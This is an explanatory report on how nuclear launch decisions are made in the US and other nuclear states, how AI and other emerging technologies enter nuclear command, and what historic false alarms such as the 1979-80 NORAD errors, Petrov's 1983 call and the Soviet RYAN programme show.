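# How emerging technologies, including AI, affect nuclear decisions and the people who make them

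## Who takes a nuclear decision, and where do new technologies enter?

Nine states have nuclear weapons. In almost all of them, one national leader appears to hold the authority to order the use of these weapons, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*. Satellites, radars, duty officers, advisers and radio links stand between that leader and the weapons, and several new technologies now affect these systems or the people who work in them. The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear and New Technologies* project lists drones and other autonomous weapons, counter-space weapons, cyber operations, artificial intelligence (AI), deepfakes and quantum technologies. Other accounts add hypersonic missiles, which fly very fast and can change course in flight. Specialists call all of these emerging and disruptive technologies, meaning new technologies whose military effects are still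 uncertain.

Most of the vocabulary comes from the Cold War. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. It fails if the attacker can destroy the victim's weapons first, so much nuclear planning is devoted to second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The United States spreads its weapons over bombers, submarines and land-based missiles partly to protect this capability, since missile silos cannot move but a submarine on patrol is very hard to find. Strategic stability means that no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first or in racing to build arms. By this definition, the relationship between two hostile countries is fairly stable if each can absorb a strike and still retaliate.

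Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. Specialists disagree about how to use the phrase. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required and the Institute for Defense Analyses did for the Pentagon, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) judged the phrase too loaded and used "employ before destruction" instead. They also report that successive US administrations have kept the option open but chosen not to rely on it.

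Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the US system contains 250 separate systems. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a patchwork that grew over decades under the competing requirements that a presidential order always get through and that no weapon ever go off without one.

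### From the sensor to the president

Suppose Russia fires missiles at the United States. American planners built their system around this case, and it is much the best documented.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send them to three places: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain detect the missiles later, in mid-flight, and estimate where they will land. The system compares the satellites' heat readings with the radars' radio echoes so that a fault in one source is not by itself mistaken for an attack. But a president under severe time pressure may decide before the radars have added any information,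 as Knight-Boyle (2025) points out in *All the King's Weapons*, a study of US launch authority.

Duty officers at NORAD and STRATCOM then have to say how sure they are. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, lists three possible answers (no, medium or high confidence), and medium is enough to bring in the president. Chambers and colleagues note that the assessment takes into account the international situation as well as the sensor reading, so the same signal will count for more during a war with Russia than in a calm period.

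Accounts of the next step differ. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once commanded STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that the alert passes through a series of calls with increasingly senior people, and that the president joins if necessary. In a massive surprise attack, he said, the officers would probably bring the president in immediately. Blair, a former missile launch officer, thought the STRATCOM commander might simply call the president's mobile phone. Either way, an emergency conference follows by telephone or video, with whichever advisers get on the line. Blair writes that some don't join in time, in both exercises and real events, and that those who do only listen unless the president asks for their views.

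The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses, including their consequences, which mostly means Russian civilian deaths, and recommends one. The responses are prepared in advance. Each president issues nuclear guidance or keeps a predecessor's, the Pentagon and STRATCOM turn it into targets and strike plans, lawyers review the plans, and planners revise them continually as targets appear and disappear. A military aide carries the resulting plans in a briefcase near the president. The briefcase once held a thick set of war plans, until Jimmy Carter complained that nobody could use it in a hurry; one of Bill Clinton's aides later likened the shortened version to a "Denny's breakfast menu". STRATCOM can draw up a new option in a crisis, but the time available limits it to a small number of weapons. The president can also do nothing and wait for more information.

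If the president picks a strike, he or she reads out a code from a card to prove identity. The codes that unlock the weapons are in the order itself, which the Pentagon command center sends out as a message of about 150 characters. Missile crews check the message against codes from their own safes. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of fifty land-based missiles, and it takes two crews turning their keys to launch them, so the missiles would still launch if the other three crews refused. Nobody can recall them after launch. If the Pentagon is out of action, STRATCOM in Omaha or a command aircraft takes over. Cortino and Murphy say one such aircraft is always in the air, while Knight-Boyle says one is always ready to take off within minutes. Blair mentions in a footnote that he knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

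Everyone on this chain except the president informs, advises or transmits orders. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president does not need the agreement of the military or Congress to launch. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but the Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. There have been exceptions to the president's sole authority. In a *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* from the Eisenhower years, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the head of the bomber and missile forces that the president had authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons themselves when an emergency clearly left no time for a presidential decision. Planners worried that an attack would cut the telephone lines, and cyber and anti-satellite weapons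 raise the same worry about communications today.

Blair (2020) argued in *Loose Cannons* that the plans and procedures, once in motion, gain a momentum that steers the president towards launching a strike prepared in advance. Chambers and colleagues disagree. Drawing on 33 interviews with current and former officials and other experts, a workshop and two tabletop exercises, they describe a process that circles between assessing the situation and weighing responses. In their account a strike is possible but is not the default, even on warning of a large attack. These claims are less opposed than they look, because a procedure that doesn't prescribe a strike could still push a frightened president towards one. No president has tested either claim. According to Chambers and colleagues, every false missile warning so far was recognised as false before it came to a presidential decision about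 nuclear use. Outsiders know about the chain from official handbooks, exercises and the memories of people who held the jobs, which are good evidence of who speaks to whom but rather weak evidence of what a president would do.

### Russia, China and Britain

Russia also gives the decision to its president. Its published deterrence policy, which Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use once Russia has reliable information about a missile launch against it, before any warhead lands. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it planned to retaliate only after absorbing a strike. The Pentagon's recent reports on the Chinese military describe a move towards launching on warning. Authority in China lies with the top party leadership, in the Central Military Commission that Xi Jinping chairs, and outsiders know little about how they would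 make a decision.

Britain has the opposite arrangement. The prime minister decides, and one of the country's four missile submarines is always at sea, carrying a handwritten letter from the prime minister that tells the captain what to do if an attack has wiped out the government. This allows Britain to wait before responding to an attack. The Russian and Chinese positions are the ones their governments have chosen to publish, and published positions can differ a good deal from war plans.

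### Three decisions that look like one

The chain above starts with an alarm. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who testified to the Senate in 2017, distinguished cases in which the military wakes up the president from cases in which the president wakes up the military. It helps to go further and distinguish three decisions that the literature often treats as one.

When people picture a nuclear decision, they usually picture a response to a warning. Nothing has exploded yet, the evidence is sensor readings, and by common estimates the president has less than ten minutes. The president must mainly judge whether the attack is real. Chambers and colleagues call this the most dangerous case and the least likely. They think the pressure to fire would be high only if an enemy were attempting a massive strike on US nuclear forces that looked likely to succeed. Even then, it would apply mainly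 to the silo missiles, because bombers can take off and submarines can hide.

A leader who is losing a war and considering using nuclear weapons first has to guess whether a strike would stop the defeat or bring on something worse. The leader already knows the war is going badly, so there is no doubtful alarm to check. Chambers and colleagues treat this mostly as an adversary's choice. Their example is a war over the Baltic states in which Russia uses nuclear weapons to split NATO, or to destroy ports and air bases, and hopes the allies will be too slow to reply. But the United States also keeps the option, and has never adopted a no-first-use policy. Knight-Boyle asked Kehler when a president might raise nuclear use unprompted, and Kehler spoke of a crisis or regional war with a nuclear adversary, or a regional conflict that had grown far beyond what anyone expected.

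Leaders may also have to decide how to answer a limited nuclear strike, perhaps on an allied air base. They would know that an attack had happened but would be unsure what the attacker meant by it and what reply would prevent the next one. Chambers and colleagues consider this the most likely situation in which the United States would think about prompt nuclear use. The pressure builds over hours or days and comes from the risk of further strikes, a worsening battlefield and allies who may lose their nerve. Chambers and colleagues describe how a strike that Washington means as a restrained signal could kill far more civilians than planned and lead the enemy to escalate.

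Striking an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them is a further case that overlaps with these. Such a strike against North Korea, for instance, could come before any nuclear explosion or after one.

Separating these decisions matters because a technology can be important for one and nearly irrelevant to another. A missile that arrives five minutes sooner affects the response to a warning but hardly affects a reply that a government debates for two days. A faked speech by the enemy's leader could do most of its damage during those two days. *Nuclear weapons decision-making under technological complexity* (Kubiak, Mishra and Stacey, 2021) describes a 2021 workshop where former decision-makers and serving officials tended to see more risk in the slower cases. Some judged that the greatest risk is nuclear use through misinterpretation or miscalculation, more probably as a conventional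 war escalates than without warning. The organisers had built the workshop around a worst-case scenario, so these judgements are informed opinion and do not measure probability.

### Where each technology touches the chain

A new technology can change the information the leader receives, the time the leader has to decide, the options available, or the leader's confidence that the country's forces will survive and receive their orders. Most new technologies change more than one of these.

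AI analysis enters the process when officers assess a warning and when planners prepare options. It could sort signals from noise faster than people can, improving the information and perhaps saving time. But according to the *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies in the *Texas National Security Review*, there have been very few real nuclear crises, so developers may have to train these systems on simulations and wargames, and the systems may be unable to explain their conclusions.

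Cyber operations can reach almost every link in the chain. An intruder might feed false data into the warning system or cut commanders off from their forces. Discovering an intruder could by itself shake a leader's confidence in the whole network. Older American equipment was partly protected because it was not connected to the internet, and Knight-Boyle expects modernisation to erode that protection.

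Counter-space weapons threaten the satellites that give the first warning of an attack and carry many of the messages, so they can deprive decision-makers of both information and time. Many of these satellites also serve conventional forces. A country that blinds one to win a conventional battle may appear to the other side to be preparing a nuclear strike.

Better sensing affects the weapons at the far end of the chain. If AI could process data from many sensors to track mobile missiles and submarines, precise conventional missiles might destroy some of them, and a leader would be less confident in the country's second strike. The same surveillance can calm a crisis when it shows staffs earlier and more clearly what the other side is doing.

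Satellites still detect the launch of a hypersonic glide vehicle, but the vehicle then separates from its rocket and manoeuvres, so officers probably cannot tell what it will hit. Cortino and Murphy also expect a large loss of warning time, but that depends on where the vehicle is launched, because ordinary long-range ballistic missiles already travel at hypersonic speed.

Drones and other autonomous weapons give leaders more options, because long-range swarms might help to find and attack nuclear forces without a nuclear weapon. They also make the information leaders receive less clear. In the workshop that Kubiak and colleagues describe, participants asked how a leader would know whether a drone attack was intentional or caused by a faulty algorithm.

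Fabricated media bypass sensors and reach leaders through broadcasts, telephones and advisers. They mislead leaders about the enemy's intentions, and checking them takes time. Kubiak and colleagues imagine the Cuban missile crisis with ten Khrushchevs on screen, all saying different things. Quantum technologies, the remaining item on the European Leadership Network's list, would mostly affect decisions through two of the routes above, by improving sensors and breaking codes.

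### What a technology can do and what a leader believes it can do

Nearly every statement in that map describes what could happen. Whether an enemy can find the submarines or corrupt the warning data is a technical question, and the answer is usually secret. Leaders act on what they believe the answer to be. Chambers and colleagues give the example of a president who fears that the command network is fragile and might feel pressure to order strikes before it fails. The fear alone could create that pressure, even if the network were sound.

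Governments can also overestimate new technology. The roundtable's *Introduction* describes how trust in new military technology tends to swing between irrational scepticism and overconfidence, and notes that hypersonic and other advanced weapons in Ukraine have not performed as predicted before the war. Governments still act on such predictions. A state that believes its missiles have become easy to find may adopt launch on warning, or let field commanders fire without asking the capital. Those changes are dangerous even if the sensors that prompted them never work.

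In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pressed the wrong button and sent residents a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a text message retracting it. The military had detected no missile, and nobody had hacked anything. Knight-Boyle asks what would have happened during a crisis with a nuclear adversary, when people who had heard a great deal about cyber attacks might have wondered whether the enemy had hacked the warning system.

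## How far has AI entered nuclear command?

Fears about a technology can be greater than its actual use justifies, so it matters how much AI the nuclear powers have put into their command systems. At the end of 2026, there is little public evidence. Nearly all of it concerns the United States, and most of it comes from the officers who run the nuclear forces or from groups that campaign to restrain those forces, neither of which has much reason to understate AI's role.

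The strongest official statement came from Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM. In written testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2026, he said that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help it interpret vast streams of data. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes this statement and one from Correll's predecessor, who said in October 2024 that AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for nuclear restraint.

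The newer statement is bolder, but it is unclear which work Correll meant. He linked it to a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce, and the Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, has nearly two million users, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. His statement could refer to either an analyst using an AI tool to summarise reports or a program that judges whether a missile attack is real.

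Correll returned to the subject in two speeches in August 2026. Salem (2026), in *STRATCOM*, reports that at the command's annual symposium he listed the modernisation of NC3 and the integration of AI among several things the Pentagon is doing at once. He did not say there that AI is going into NC3, though a listener could easily hear it that way. He added that today's decisions about nuclear modernisation would serve the country for 50 to 70 years. At an intelligence conference in Tampa he said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly, for tasks from sensing to command and control, would gain a "possibly existential advantage". He said the United States is "not where we need to be yet", because programmes often fail to mature and agencies do not share their data. He also said that AI will not replace people in key decisions.

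Outside observers describe AI's entry into nuclear command differently, but their judgements are mostly compatible. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) in June that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. In September Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, described integration as already under way in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support (software that offers assessments or options while a person decides). Scharre and Depp were talking about priorities, and they said that nuclear work had not stopped. Williams was counting everything that touches the nuclear forces, including the wider information environment,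 and her examples of AI already in use come from conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran.

### Four places inside the system

The type of evidence about AI in nuclear command differs between early warning, intelligence, planning and cyber defence. An official who runs a system may have confirmed that it uses AI, an agency or contractor may have announced a plan to add it, or outsiders may have inferred its use from what AI does elsewhere in the military.

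In early warning, AI is at the planning stage. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that US systems already detect and track launches semi-automatically, and that people then interpret the results. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, so that operators would see fewer false tracks. In 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi also describes software that could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier launches, or notice odd readings that suggest a broken sensor.

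Such software would have plenty of launches to learn from, because countries often test missiles and put up satellites, but no nuclear attacks. It could therefore become very good at recognising a missile but still be little help in judging whether the missile is part of an attack. Agahi notes that this judgement depends on the political and military context.

STRATCOM's claims about AI may not cover missile warning. According to *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll's written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee before his appointment, Space Command runs the warning sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the computer system that combines the data, while STRATCOM is responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system. He wrote that he wanted to feed data from more kinds of sensors into missile warning. More data would make sorting software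 more useful, but he did not mention AI in that answer.

AI's use in nuclear command is closest to being confirmed in intelligence on an adversary's forces. Correll's March testimony was about analysing data, and STRATCOM depends on the Defense Intelligence Agency for much of its information. In Tampa, he said that AI can flag signs of change long before an analyst would spot them. It is reasonable to infer from his words that STRATCOM uses AI to follow, for example, Chinese mobile missiles, but this evidence doesn't establish that it does, and any such use would be secret.

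The public evidence on AI in planning and option-building consists of ambitions. In Tampa, Correll said that AI can provide decision-support tools and wargaming systems that model missions quickly, but he did not say that it prepares nuclear strike options. Kimball fears that such tools could lead to a president with little time receiving a menu of strikes devised by an algorithm. An algorithm of that kind might let STRATCOM draw up larger new options in a crisis than it can now.

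Cyber defence is the only use of AI inside NC3 that Scharre and Depp named as continuing. Correll told the Senate committee that NC3's cybersecurity had improved greatly over two years, partly because Congress had set aside money for it, and that the director of the Defense Information Systems Agency is responsible for monitoring and defending the networks. He did not mention AI there either, so the claim that AI is used this way rests on Scharre and Depp, who are well-informed outsiders. Cyber defence is probably the least controversial use, because software that looks for intruders has no part in judging an attack or choosing a reply. It could still affect a president indirectly, since a false report of an intruder could shake the president's confidence as much as a true one.

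Errors in one of these places can spread to the others. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned about this in 2025 in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He wrote that some small effects of AI might differ little from what happened before, but that compounding failures could be catastrophic, and that no current simulation captures all of nuclear command in a real crisis. Few studies have tried to assess AI across the full system.

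Some former officials think AI should go into most of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear and technology policy at the State Department and the White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people who want no AI in NC3 are "profoundly wrong". He expects large benefits for early warning and would keep AI out only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. His recommendation doesn't show how much AI these systems already use.

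### AI outside the nuclear system

In a war with a nuclear-armed country, a president would make nuclear decisions using the same briefings on enemy losses, troop movements and likely next moves that inform the rest of the war. Those briefings would come from intelligence staffs and conventional commands, which already use AI.

The main example is the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran. Scharre and Depp named the intelligence analysis and planning for it as the most notable recent military use of AI. According to Agahi, US forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which made targeting much faster. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents the strike as a warning about failing to check AI assessments properly against the underlying intelligence. The use of AI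 in the campaign does not prove that AI caused the strike, and armies misidentified targets long before they had such software. But a leader in a nuclear crisis could face the same kind of error, a false item in a briefing that everyone assumes someone else has checked.

Such an error could affect all three decisions described in the previous section. Officers judge a missile warning partly by the international situation, so if AI-assisted intelligence has just reported that the enemy is dispersing its missiles, a radar signal will look more like an attack even if the radar uses no AI. A leader who is losing a war and considering using nuclear weapons first relies on battlefield reports to judge how bad the position is. After a limited nuclear strike, the government would rely on its analysts to work out what the attacker intended. AI could therefore influence all three decisions even if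 a government kept it out of its nuclear command system. Williams makes the related point that promises of human control mean less if the person in control depends on a machine's assessment.

The equipment overlaps too. Kimball says the Pentagon plans to integrate its conventional and nuclear command systems. If it does, an enemy's cyber attack on the conventional side could cause the same misunderstanding as an attack on a shared satellite, and a badly configured program for conventional operations could cause problems in the nuclear system.

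The Iran war is only a limited test of this because Iran has no nuclear weapons. Its leaders had no nuclear decision to make when the bombing began, so the war cannot show how a nuclear-armed government would react to a similar campaign.

### Stopping missiles before launch

"Left of launch" is military jargon for stopping a missile before it takes off, for example by cyber attack, sabotage or bombing the launcher. The term comes from drawing a missile attack as a timeline that runs from left to right. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (June 2026) contends that the debate about AI and launch orders has overlooked the danger of such attacks. In its account, US policy has moved towards hitting missiles on the ground, and AI companies now offer to predict launches. It argues that commanders impressed by the Iran campaign, which killed the country's supreme leader and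 much of its security leadership, will find a pre-emptive strike on nuclear forces more tempting, and that keeping a human in charge of American launches would do nothing to prevent this.

Official documents support the first step fairly well. The magazine quotes a 2014 memo in which the chiefs of the Army and Navy asked for a more affordable approach to missile defence that included "left-of-launch" and other "non-kinetic" means, which don't rely on physical impact or explosives. In 2019 the first Trump administration published a review of missile defence. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who criticised the review at the time, said it gave attacks on launchers the same status as interceptors and hardened shelters, and so came close to describing a first-strike capability.

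Correll was more guarded in his answers to the Senate committee in 2025. He described Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, as a defence that would guarantee the country's second strike. But he said STRATCOM also needs conventional hypersonic weapons against "distant, defended, and time-critical threats" in all phases of a conflict. A missile that a crew is preparing to launch is an obvious example, although Correll did not give it. He presented these weapons as a way to avoid nuclear use and control escalation, but that might not reassure an adversary whose missiles were the targets.

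The New Republic's evidence about AI is weaker. It centres on Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions. A trade magazine reported in 2024 that Rhombus also tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. The New Republic takes this as a sign that left-of-launch work has been under way for some time, but a company can track launches without predicting them or attacking the launchers. Rhombus reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which about 25,000, or 78%, were accurate. Even a higher rate would be weak evidence that its software can predict launches, because launches are rare. If an enemy prepared an attack on one day in a thousand and the software judged 95% of days correctly, it would raise about fifty false alarms over a thousand days, and probably one true one.

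The largest claim, that the AI behind the Iran campaign is "now coming to the nuclear arsenal", goes beyond these documents, which concern the other side's missiles and how to stop them. An AI system that hunted those missiles could be entirely separate from US nuclear command, but it would still affect nuclear decisions in both countries. The US president might get a new option before any nuclear explosion, and the adversary's leader might lose confidence in being able to launch a second strike, an effect that Shanahan has described as especially destabilising.

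Rhombus officials told Politico that during a confrontation between India and Pakistan they had identified activity at Pakistani bases that could be mistaken for nuclear preparations, and that this helped reduce the tension. The company has an interest in the story, and the claim appears without either government's account.

### Russia, China and the others

Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into both their conventional forces and their nuclear command systems, but he gives no evidence for China or Russia. Two months earlier, his organisation, the Arms Control Association, was more careful in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which described militaries as adding AI to all their operations, "including potentially" NC3. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the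 White House under Joe Biden, told ChinaTalk that how each country integrates AI into its military is "a well-kept secret".

Most of what governments publish on this subject is promises about the role of humans. In a May 2026 report to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia called the decisive role of human judgement in its nuclear forces an "immutable constant". Russia also inherited Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for launching a retaliatory strike. China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep either promise while AI sorted its warning data and drafted its strike options. McGuire still considers China's statement an achievement, because Beijing rarely says anything about nuclear policy.

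Britain and France have made commitments similar to the American one, which also leave open what their software does. There is hardly anything on India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Kimball cites an Indian attack during the 2025 war with Pakistan as a case of the danger that AI-guided weapons might strike nuclear infrastructure, but gives no details. Even so, it would be an example of AI in conventional weapons, not in nuclear command. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, writes that all nine nuclear-armed states are building and deploying faster military AI, but this claim is about military AI in general.

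Governments have to plan around these gaps. Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* reports Correll's warning that AI may help adversaries speed up their targeting, shorten the time for decisions and raise the risk of escalation. He may have classified evidence for that. Officials in Moscow and Beijing can read his testimony that AI is integral to STRATCOM's mission, but they have to guess what he meant.

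## What have warning systems done to the organisations that run them?

Computers have sorted missile warnings since about 1960, so the nuclear powers have long experience with machines that are sometimes wrong about an attack. When the machines were wrong, the officers on duty were often unsure whether missiles were coming, and no experiment can reproduce that. But only a few cases are well documented, governments still keep many of the papers secret, and no American alarm reached the point where a president had to make a decision. The record is therefore better evidence about warning staffs and intelligence services than about leaders.

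### American false alarms, 1960 to 1980

On 5 October 1960 a new American radar in Greenland signalled a Soviet missile attack after picking up echoes from the Moon as it rose over Norway. The warning had a stated certainty of 99.9%, according to the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI's summary of an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando. By the usual account, an officer at NORAD asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was and learned that he was in New York, attending the United Nations. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents published by the National Security Archive, a private research institute in Washington, draws on an official history. It adds that the staff quickly recognised the mistake, so the 99.9% figure makes the episode sound closer to war than it was.

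On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens falsely showed a large Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command center and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers got into the live display, and nobody could explain how. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had been refused the money. Pentagon briefers said instead that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, and many accounts still repeat this.

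Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, told a colleague that his military assistant woke him by telephone at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. In his account, the assistant called a third time, a minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The assistant's notes, which came out much later, suggest that Brzezinski may have combined two different alarms.

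NORAD's computers also sent SAC and the Pentagon routine messages giving the number of missiles launched, normally 000. On 3 June 1980 some of the zeros turned into twos, so the messages reported 2 missiles from submarines and then 200. SAC sent bomber crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines. A flying command post in the Pacific took off after officers had established that the warning was false, and it stayed up for several hours. The fault came back on 6 June. Officials blamed a 46-cent chip, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests.

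In both years the officers had good reason to doubt the warnings, because the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual. The false data had arisen between the sensors and the screens, and NORAD could check both. But the procedures didn't require anyone to do so first. Brown explained that any warning, false or otherwise, would force SAC to raise the alert status of its bombers. The rule was reasonable for bombers, which are easy to destroy on the ground and easy to call back, but it meant that a faulty chip could cause military movements that Soviet officers might see. When journalists asked whether this could start a chain reaction, a defense official said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

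After the false alarms, NORAD got a separate test computer, and its commander now had to determine that the country was under attack before anyone went beyond basic precautions. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, had written after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

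On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites signalled five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the satellite command centre, judged the alarm false. He had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, and no radar confirmed these five. In the popular version, which Orlando repeats, Petrov's orders were to report the launch, his superiors would almost certainly have fired back if he had, and his inaction saved the world.

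Petrov did report the alarm, and told his superiors by telephone that it was false. He couldn't have hidden it, because the computer automatically passed such alarms up to the command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, each of which would have assessed it.

It is harder to say whether a launch would have followed if he had confirmed the attack. Bruce Blair, the former missile officer, thought that Soviet leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. The argument against Blair's view is that the Soviet Union had organised its forces to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. A satellite warning could at most have led the General Staff to issue a preliminary command that readied the forces, and the missiles would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union was still developing an option to launch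 while under attack.

Some American evidence points the other way. The PFIAB, which advises the US president on intelligence, reported in 1990 that about 95% of the Soviet silo missiles could launch within minutes, and that in most simulated American strikes they left their silos before the warheads arrived. But the crews in those exercises were expecting the order, and the ability to fire quickly doesn't show that the Soviets planned to fire on a satellite's report alone. *H-Diplo Article Review 1024* (Torigian, 2021) also gives a political reason for caution: Soviet leaders may have been reluctant to believe their warning system because they thought an attack unlikely. Someone above Petrov would therefore probably have rejected the alarm. He had no way of knowing that, and he was contradicting a system whose designers were particularly proud that the computer made the assessment.

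The only alarm known to have reached a national leader was caused by a Norwegian research rocket. On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched the large rocket to study the northern lights, and Russian radar crews thought it might be a missile from a submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the crews. Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the officers tracking the rocket could see that it was heading away from Russia. Specialists disagree about how dangerous this was. Yeltsin's remark is weak evidence that he came near a decision, and relations with the West were fairly good at the time.

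### RYAN

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union also ran a warning system that consisted mostly of people. The documents use its name, RYAN (from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack"), for both a computer model of the balance of power and a separate worldwide watch for signs of an attack. RYAN is usually described instead as a computer that counted signs of a Western first strike and scored the danger.

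The PFIAB report contains most of what outsiders know about the model. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed it in the 1970s and told the Politburo, the top party leadership, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without such a model. The program used 40,000 weighted military, economic and political elements, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees supplied its data. It set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power relative to that. The experts considered the country safe from a first strike at 60, with a comfortable margin at 70. At 40 the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior, and the KGB and the military would tell the leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

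The KGB read this number as a measure of danger because its analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The model could not check that assumption. Growth in the American economy would lower the Soviet score just as new American missiles would, regardless of American intentions. The PFIAB suspected that Soviet leaders trusted the model because nearly all of them had trained as engineers. But it said it did not know how much the model influenced their thinking, and it found no evidence of Politburo plans that depended on the score.

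The KGB's watch for signs of a nuclear attack began in May 1981, when its head, Yuri Andropov, announced it at a conference of senior officers. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) presents KGB papers that survived in the files of the Stasi, the East German security service. In February 1983 Moscow sent its London office a list of twenty tasks, which included estimating the stocks in blood banks and observing the heads of churches and banks. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) is far longer than that list. Officers were to look for an unusual number of official cars near the White House, lights on in government offices in the evening, politicians who left receptions early or came home from holiday, and former presidents arriving in Washington. By 1986 there were 292 indicators.

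Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, described how the KGB's reporting rules created alarm in Moscow. Headquarters gave its officers a list of signs to look for, all of which pointed towards an attack. Officers had to report any signs they found, even if they thought the signs meant nothing. The reports left out these doubts, and headquarters became alarmed and asked for more. Gordievsky called this a vicious circle. By following the rules, an officer could help convince Moscow of something he thought was nonsense.

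The warning system's design made this worse. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no sign in the files that the KGB or the Stasi had ranked the indicators or given them numerical weights, and attempts to process them by computer ran into software problems that apparently nobody solved. In 1986 the East Germans reported that they could cover 226 of the 292 indicators. If each of these had an independent 2% chance of appearing on a given day for some innocent reason, four or five would appear on an average day, and only about one day in a hundred would have none. Without a record of how many signs were normal, officers could not tell whether a week with many signs was alarming or just busy.

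Soviet behaviour could also trigger some of the indicators. The catalogue counted Western press statements about Soviet aggressiveness as a sign of coming attack, so the outcry after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983 would have counted. The KGB and the Stasi also treated reassuring evidence as a possible threat. Their good agents at NATO headquarters supplied detailed knowledge of its procedures for detecting an attack in time to mount a defence, but the two services concluded that NATO could use the same procedures to prepare an attack of its own.

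Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, considered RYAN a burdensome waste of time. In 1984 he added a note to the record of a meeting with the KGB, asking for constant checks on whether events really amounted to a crisis. At the same meeting, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence worried that the indicators might be misleading. Neither man stopped the programme. The KGB created 300 posts for it, Wolf's service built its own situation centre, and monthly reports continued until at least April 1989, well after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to make peace with the West.

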